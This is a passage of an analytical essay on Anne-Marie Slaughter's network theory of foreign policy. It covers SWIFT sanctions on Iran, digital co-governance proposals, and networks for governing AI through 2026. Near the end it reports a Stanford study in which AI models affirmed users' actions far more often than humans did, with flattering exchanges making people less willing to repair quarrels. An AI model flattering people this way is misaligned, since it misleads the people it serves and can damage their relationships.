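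Hafner-Burton (2018), reviewing the book in Political Science Quarterly, admires the vision but doubts that states will flatten hierarchies they have "jealously crafted and guarded". She adds that trust takes scarce time and effort to build, and that too many voices can produce a cacophony. The UN Charter illustrates the first difficulty, since any amendment needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, who have the most to lose. Slaughter calls revising the Charter a Pandora's box but warns that rising powers will create their own institutions if they have to wait too long. Docking seems much more feasible, because it can connect networks to the UN without taking away anyone's veto.

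### Closed states, and a closing United States

Slaughter asks the United States to oppose the digital walls that closed states build, and to defend a single global internet. She accepts that this may mean helping competitors of American platforms, because other countries will be more willing to stay on one internet if American firms don't dominate it. She would start with allies that embrace open society and open government, and link their economies and societies closely. But she would not simply shut closed states out. She approves of the security network that Ash Carter proposed for Asia, partly because he invited China to join.

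Slaughter also wants international law to protect people as well as states. She supports the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that a government loses its claim to be left alone if it fails to shield its people from atrocities. The UN's version allows collective action through the Security Council, which authorised the use of force in Libya in 2011. Her aims conflict, because a closed government has good reasons to decline an invitation to connect if it is also told that connection will weaken its control and that outsiders may intervene if it treats its people badly enough.

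Slaughter nevertheless believes that the web will win a place in the international order, and calls the logic "inexorable". She reasons that people sooner or later overthrow governments that don't put them first, and that technology makes this easier. The New Republic finds this "perhaps too deterministic", pointing to the rapid spread of border walls and the chaos that followed the Arab uprisings. The objection seems right, and Slaughter supplies some of the evidence for it. She concedes that technology has given governments more power too. She also cites the failed Turkish coup of July 2016 as proof that networks defeat control of information, because President Erdoğan used FaceTime to get around the soldiers who had seized television stations. But the government he saved this way then restricted information itself, jailing many journalists and, in 2017, blocking Wikipedia.

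The same review offers some evidence for Slaughter's view. When the Trump administration announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris agreement, more than thirty mayors, three governors and over a hundred business leaders began preparing a pledge to meet the American targets anyway. Cities and companies can act when a national government withdraws, although a mayor cannot set national fuel standards.

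Agranoff (2017), in *Networks and Governments*, praises Slaughter for recognising that networks grow out of governments and work alongside them, while other enthusiasts expect networks to replace them. This makes her account more realistic but her strategy more vulnerable to elections. She finished the book before the 2016 presidential election and addressed the strategy to whoever won. Schmemann, reviewing the book for the New York Times in *A new rule book for the Great Game*, kept wanting to ask her how the strategy applied to a world in which many Americans and Europeans were choosing "closed". He thought the consequences of that choice would make a fascinating follow-up. Mark Malloch-Brown wrote in the Financial Times, in a passage that the bookseller Akademika reprints, that Slaughter was at odds with "the new Washington" because she did not see foreign policy as a zero-sum game.

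Slaughter told Time in March 2017 that the chessboard was "resurgent". That is consistent with her book, which argues for using both views, but it doesn't answer Schmemann. Her strategy can work despite closed states elsewhere, because it begins with a group of open ones. It is much harder to carry out if the United States, which was supposed to do the organising, is closed.

### Hubs as weapons

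A government can also exploit open networks without closing anything at home. *The chessboard and the networks*, a review published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, says that control through networks is part of the digital era in open systems as well as closed ones, and that Trump may have other ideas about what networks are for. Two years after Slaughter's book appeared, the political scientists Farrell and Newman turned this kind of worry into a theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019).

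Farrell and Newman's argument starts from the same network science as Slaughter's, in which a few hubs come to dominate because newcomers tend to join the best-connected nodes. Companies usually build these hubs for efficiency, but every hub operates under some government's laws. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard observe every cell. The government can also deny its adversaries access, which they call the chokepoint effect. In a set of slides, Newman and Farrell (2019) say that scholars had missed this because they "misread the map", seeing decentralised networks where there were hubs.

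SWIFT, one of their main cases, is a cooperative based in Belgium that carries messages between banks but does not move money itself. When an Indian refinery buys Iranian oil, its bank can use a SWIFT message to tell other banks whom to pay, and the banks then adjust the accounts they hold with one another. Linking thirty Iranian banks with 200 foreign banks takes 230 secure connections through a hub and 6,000 without one. The banks could fall back on telex or fax, but these are slower and easier to get wrong.

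The United States first used the hub for surveillance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records of international transfers, which it could do because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. SWIFT later moved the storage of messages within Europe out of the United States, so Washington had to negotiate with the European Union for access.

SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when members of the US Congress threatened it with sanctions unless it cut off Iran. In March the European Union, which also wanted to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about thirty of them. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but a European embargo and other American sanctions took effect around then too, so nobody can say how much of the fall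 was due to SWIFT. The banks regained access in 2016, after the nuclear deal. Slaughter rightly presents the talks behind that deal as a success for a small core of cooperating negotiators, but Iran was negotiating under the pressure of having been shut out of a network.

In May 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions. Farrell and Newman point out that many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. European governments still supported the deal, and France's finance minister objected to America acting as the world's economic policeman, but SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks that November. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, which completed one transaction and closed in 2023. The United States, which had exercised power with the Europeans over Iran in 2012, was by 2018 exercising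 power over the Europeans as well.

This damages Slaughter's claim, first made in 2009 and repeated in the book, that the power of connectedness "is not the power to impose outcomes", because sometimes it is. She does mention that banks use SWIFT because other banks do, and she lists control over who can connect among the sources of state power. But she associates gatekeeping mainly with Ramo's closed systems. The SWIFT case shows that a government can also become a gatekeeper through its influence over a hub that almost everyone was free to join.

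The case also creates a problem for open order building. Slaughter urges the United States not to stand by while Europe or Japan builds separate systems for finance and other essential services. After 2018, a European official could reply that a separate system was the only protection against Washington. Allies will integrate their networks with America's more willingly if they trust it not to use the hubs against them, so her strategy requires the United States to give up, or at least strictly limit, a weapon its officials find very useful. She does not appear to have replied to Farrell and Newman directly.

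Much of her account still holds. Farrell and Newman agree with her that position in a network is a source of power, and their evidence supports her 2009 prediction that the best-connected state would be the central player, though in a less friendly way than she had in mind. Governments still need "power with" to vaccinate children or coordinate rescuers after an earthquake, because cutting off banks helps with neither. Farrell and Newman also strengthen her case for smaller, more distributed hubs, which would prevent any single government from closing the only route.

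Her point about leaving a network also holds up, and it suggests a limit on weaponised interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". The advantage depends on the target having no alternative or, as the New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* puts it, on "exit costs". Iran's banks were too few to hurt SWIFT by leaving and too dependent on foreign banks to manage without it. China and Russia have since built their own payment messaging systems, and the European Union gave Russia more reason to use them when it removed several Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022. Neither system comes close to replacing SWIFT, but each new exclusion gives more banks a reason to leave together.

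## Technology platforms, digital rules and AI

Technology companies own many of the world's hubs, though SWIFT belongs to the banks that use it. Slaughter's book treats these companies both as foreign policy actors in their own right and as suppliers of tools that governments can use. Her later work focuses more on who should make the rules for them. She wrote her two main articles on that question with Fadi Chehadé, who from 2012 to 2016 ran ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

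### Companies with a foreign policy

The book's main example is Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on geopolitical problems. Its president, Jared Cohen, had worked for Slaughter at the State Department, where he wished that corporations had policy planning staffs like hers. Jigsaw made a tool to protect election monitors, human rights groups and independent news sites from cyberattacks. It also made Montage, which helps investigators sort through the thousands of hours of conflict footage that people upload to YouTube every day.

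As evidence of how powerful companies have become, Slaughter points out that many have a market capitalisation larger than the GDP of a small country. This comparison is misleading, because market capitalisation reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make in future, while GDP is what a country produces in a single year. Companies' actions are better evidence. Slaughter writes that ExxonMobil finances private armies, employs former diplomats and in some countries has as much influence as any government.

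Technology companies also hold the data that a network designer needs. Calls, messages and meetings leave digital traces, and Slaughter compares the result to a time-lapse photograph of a city at night, in which the busiest roads shine brightest. In theory, anyone with the data could map who is connected to whom, when and how. She adds that this is "subject to a new generation of privacy and security regulation", but says little about what the regulation should contain. Its content matters because a map that helps an aid agency find a village's most trusted people would also help secret police find them.

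Slaughter is hopeful but wary about the sharing economy, in which people use platforms such as Airbnb to earn money from things they own. The business professor Arun Sundararajan thinks these platforms could spread production across millions of small providers without losing much of the efficiency of large firms. But Slaughter compares the imbalance between Uber and one of its drivers to that between a nineteenth-century mine owner and a miner, and thinks the answer must include some form of collective bargaining. She also rejects Ramo's view that today's platform monopolies will last, citing a railway trust and the telephone company AT&T. These are good examples, though the US government had to break up both.

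In August 2017, a few months after the book appeared, the New York Times reported that Slaughter's think tank, New America, was parting with its Open Markets group, which campaigned against monopolies. According to the report, the group's leader, Barry Lynn, had praised a European fine on Google, and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor, had complained to Slaughter. She denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's lack of openness and collegiality. A group of current and former fellows wrote a letter expressing concern.

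The book contains almost nothing about AI, and its index has no entry for artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks. In the introduction Slaughter remarks that "many very bad things could happen" once people can build neural networks much faster than the human brain, then returns to the foreign policy makers of her own day. Her example closest to the AI industry is probably Samasource, a social enterprise that divides data projects among workers in developing countries, which she uses as a simple example of a cumulation network. The company later labelled text for OpenAI, and Time reported in 2023 that some of its Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour reading descriptions of violence and abuse. Slaughter's point about Uber drivers would also apply to these workers.

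### Rules that anyone may adopt

In *How to govern a digitally networked world* (2019), Slaughter and Chehadé argue that existing international institutions are too slow for digital technology and that no government or group of governments can regulate it alone. They propose digital co-governance, in which governments, companies and civic groups design the rules together in linked, self-governing networks.

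Facial-recognition data is one of the issues they name, along with sharing patients' records with insurers and hidden advertising aimed at children. They don't work through an example, but the process would go roughly like this:

1. A central hub convenes a group, which might include police forces, shops, software companies and civil liberties organisations, and makes sure it has the right experts.
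2. The group writes a norm, meaning a rule with guidelines for carrying it out. The norm might require shops to tell customers about the cameras and delete their face data after thirty days.
3. The hub publishes the norm and shares it with other groups, so that people working on children's data, for instance, can borrow from it.
4. Any company or city may adopt the norm, but none has to.
5. If voluntary adoption isn't enough, governments may pass a law as a last resort, ideally using the norm as a blueprint.

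This has advantages, since the people writing the rules would understand the technology and a legislature that did have to act would start with a text companies had already tried. The difficulty is companies that make money by doing what the norm forbids. Clearview AI, for example, built a database of billions of faces from photographs on the internet, mostly without asking anyone. A voluntary rule against this would have put it out of business, so it had a strong reason not to adopt one. But national law also needs cooperation across borders to work, which supports part of Slaughter and Chehadé's case. Several European regulators fined Clearview and had trouble collecting, because the company is American and disputes their authority.

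They say their approach is proven, and cite the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Financial Stability Board and ICANN as models. The Basel Committee's standards are not legally binding, and central bankers and supervisors do agree on them as peers. But those officials then impose the standards on banks in their own countries. The committee is therefore a good precedent for designing rules in a network, but a poor one for letting companies decide whether to follow them.

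### A network for each job

In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), Slaughter and Chehadé applied these ideas to AI. The title refers to a 1957 meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. The movement that grew out of it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Slaughter and Chehadé want a similar movement for AI, which they say also poses an existential risk. But they think the new movement should mostly connect and align the scores of existing efforts.

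They take four functions of AI governance from a paper published that month. They don't name it, but it is almost certainly *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues. The functions are ensuring safe development and use, spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risks.

Slaughter and Chehadé favour a cumulation network for AI safety, with an authoritative hub that collects evidence of harm, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. They point to a proposed Global AI Observatory with this design. The IPCC is very good at establishing what scientists agree on, but each of its major assessments takes six years or more. According to a later paper that Slaughter co-wrote, the computing power used to train leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months. At that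 rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. An observatory would have to publish much more often than the IPCC to be useful.

Slaughter and Chehadé also concede that such a hub cannot act quickly on what it learns. For that, they write, the world still needs a hierarchical institution that can make and carry out decisions, "such as a functioning UN Security Council". The book likewise says that networks need hierarchy to make quick decisions. But the Council would struggle to function in this role, because the United States and China, which are home to the leading AI companies, can each veto any action against those companies.

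They suggest a combined innovation and collaboration network to spread benefits. Its many far-flung members would supply ideas, and a few hubs, perhaps one for each region or development goal, would put these into practice and guard against exploitation. They think AI is too broad and moves too fast for a few central authorities to regulate, so they return to digital co-governance, with many linked hubs modelled on the bodies that run the internet. They offer no separate design for the fourth function, managing geopolitical risks, though rivalry between the United States and China could easily undermine the other three.

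### What ICANN can enforce

Slaughter and Chehadé's best-developed precedent is internet governance. The World Wide Web Consortium writes technical standards, the Internet Governance Forum discusses policy, and ICANN coordinates addresses with help from dozens of self-organised groups. To show that these bodies can also handle political questions, they cite ICANN's refusal of a Ukrainian request in 2022, after Russia invaded. Ukrainian officials had asked it to remove .ru, the ending of most Russian web addresses, from the root zone, the master directory that computers use to find each part of the internet.

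This shows that ICANN could resist pressure from a government with wide international sympathy, but not that it could make anyone do anything, because it could refuse simply by leaving the directory unchanged. ICANN's chief executive also told Ukraine that the organization had no authority to impose sanctions, so it dealt with the political question mainly by declining to decide it.

ICANN has some power to enforce its rules. Companies need its accreditation to sell .com addresses, for example, and may lose it if they break their contracts. More importantly, most network operators follow the common directory because they would cut themselves off if they didn't. Safety rules for AI are different. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a product for safety tests. A company that runs the tests gives up 3, but its tests make the world safer, which is worth 2 to each company.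 If both run them, each gains 1 (2 + 2 − 3). If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a well-designed forum won't solve it without some way to change the payoffs.

Co-governance should therefore work better for some AI rules than for others. Companies have good reasons to agree on how their systems exchange data or label AI-generated images, because a shared format is more useful to everyone. They have weaker reasons to keep an expensive promise about safety. A body enforcing such a promise would need to control something AI companies can't do without, such as advanced chips or access to a large market, and governments currently control those.

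### Slaughter on AI since 2024

Slaughter's CV lists three articles from 2024 to 2026 with AI in the title, and only one is about governance. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (2024), LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues treat AI and the society around it as a complex adaptive system, in which many actors respond to one another and small changes can have large and surprising effects. It has eighteen authors, including Robert Axelrod, known for his work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it is hard to tell how much of it reflects Slaughter's own views. The paper came out of a workshop, and New America's *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* describes it as less than a full analysis of international institutions.

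The paper is still tougher on companies than Slaughter's articles with Chehadé. LaForge and colleagues warn that a handful of American and Chinese firms control most of the data and computing power and will help govern AI "either intentionally or by default". They want countries to share computing centres and build public research hubs on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, perhaps paying for them with a tax on wealth or on AI companies' excess profits. They also favour the Global AI Observatory, with offices in several regions and a database of incidents.

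They describe accountability as three layers, with transparency at the bottom, voluntary standards and public pressure in the middle, and binding liability laws at the top. They argue that policy makers should strengthen all three and should not give AI companies a blanket shield from lawsuits. Their system involves courts from the start, whereas in the 2019 proposal governments turned to law only when voluntary norms had failed. Courts can correct mistakes case by case, which suits a technology nobody can predict. But they usually act after someone has been hurt, so they are little help against a catastrophe.

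The two other articles are about family life. The more recent, Slaughter and Patel Thompson's *The intelligence that AI is missing* (2026), argues that AI lacks "relational intelligence", the ability to sustain a connection over time. They imagine a girl whose football match clashes with a friend's birthday party. A chatbot would probably recommend the match because her teammates are counting on her, they say, without asking what the friendship means to the family. If the friend's parents then felt hurt, it would probably offer reassurance when it would be better to apologise. They cite a Stanford study with 2,405 participants, in which eleven AI models affirmed people's actions 49 per cent more often than other humans did. The study also found that a single flattering exchange made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

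The football story is a guess about what chatbots would say, but the Stanford result is worrying if many people now take their quarrels to AI. The article calls for new tests of relational reasoning and more data on how people handle their relationships. Its co-author Avni Patel Thompson runs a company that makes an AI assistant for families, so she has a commercial interest in the proposal. Collecting the data would also raise the privacy problem from Slaughter's book, but with more intimate information. The article does not discuss how governments should regulate AI.

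### Networks and governments in 2025 and 2026

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also support governing AI through networks. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, they argue that a central world authority would be premature and that a "network of networks" can adapt faster. Their best example begins with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted in 2023. The code was based on voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading companies. The OECD, a larger group of mostly rich countries, then worked with companies and others on a system for reporting how well developers follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting it. This is fairly close to what Slaughter and Chehadé had in mind, though governments did most of the convening.

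Kerry and colleagues also value redundancy, because if one forum stalls, another can carry on. Redundancy works very well on the internet, where a message needs only one working route. If five independent routes each fail half the time, the message still has a 97 per cent chance of getting through. Safety rules for the most powerful AI systems may need every company to comply, because a single company that ignores them could do great damage. If ten companies each have a 90 per cent chance of complying, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35 per cent. Extra forums improve that chance only if they make companies more likely to comply. They also take time, and a poor country with three officials working on AI can't send them to twenty meetings.

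Kerry helped with the plan that made ICANN fully independent of the US government. He and his colleagues think this precedent shows that self-organised governance can last, but they also think AI raises much broader questions of public policy and needs more government involvement. They add that engineers have had to fix security and privacy weaknesses in the internet's original design.

The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024, shows what a network of experts can do. Its members, mostly government bodies that study how to test AI models, compare methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is more accurate, since the network can measure a model's dangers but cannot order a company to fix them. China, which has its own network of universities and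 research institutes, is not a member.

The European Union belongs to that network and does have enforcement powers, under its own AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Yet much of the detail comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which a large group of companies, experts and civic organisations drafted in something like co-governance. Slaughter and Chehadé propose starting with norms and using law as a last resort. The EU instead passed the law first, which gave companies a strong reason to help write the norms. This order seems more likely to work when the rules are expensive to follow.

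Some of the people the rules would bind now want stronger law too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to earlier warnings from AI companies by calling for urgent international legal regulation. Harold Koh was the State Department's top lawyer while Slaughter ran policy planning there. These proposals fit her 2023 admission that swift action needs a hierarchy, but they leave much less room for voluntary norms than she did in 2019.

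States may also be unwilling to share control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected several overlapping institutions to govern AI, many of them open only to sovereign states. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) argues that AI companies are aligning themselves with states in rival blocs. If so, companies will often take part in co-governance networks as allies of a particular state rather than independently.

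Events in 2026 give this view some support. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) finds that the UN's forum on AI is making progress and that corporate leaders are taking part in the discussions, but that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are moving apart. In July, Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai at which China and 28 other countries launched a joint initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

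The US government has also shown how much control it has over American companies. In 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. For foreign customers, the effect was much like that of SWIFT cutting off Iran's banks.

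But "aligning" may be too friendly a word. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, describes another dispute between Anthropic and the government, in which the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its bans on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused. Within a day the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, and Anthropic said it would go to court. A company that can refuse the Pentagon is a political actor in its own right, as Slaughter argued in 2017, but it has far less power than the government.

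If AI is dividing into blocs, the most useful of Slaughter's proposals may be the "dual-track strategy" that LaForge and colleagues recommend in the 2024 paper, which deals with the function she and Chehadé left without a design. Democracies would cooperate closely with each other but keep channels open to everyone else, including hotlines between rivals and regular exchanges about shared dangers, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Rivals would not have to trust each other much or give up control of their companies. Kerry and colleagues report that the United States and China had already begun to discuss how to keep autonomous weapons from starting a war by accident, but were discussing little else.
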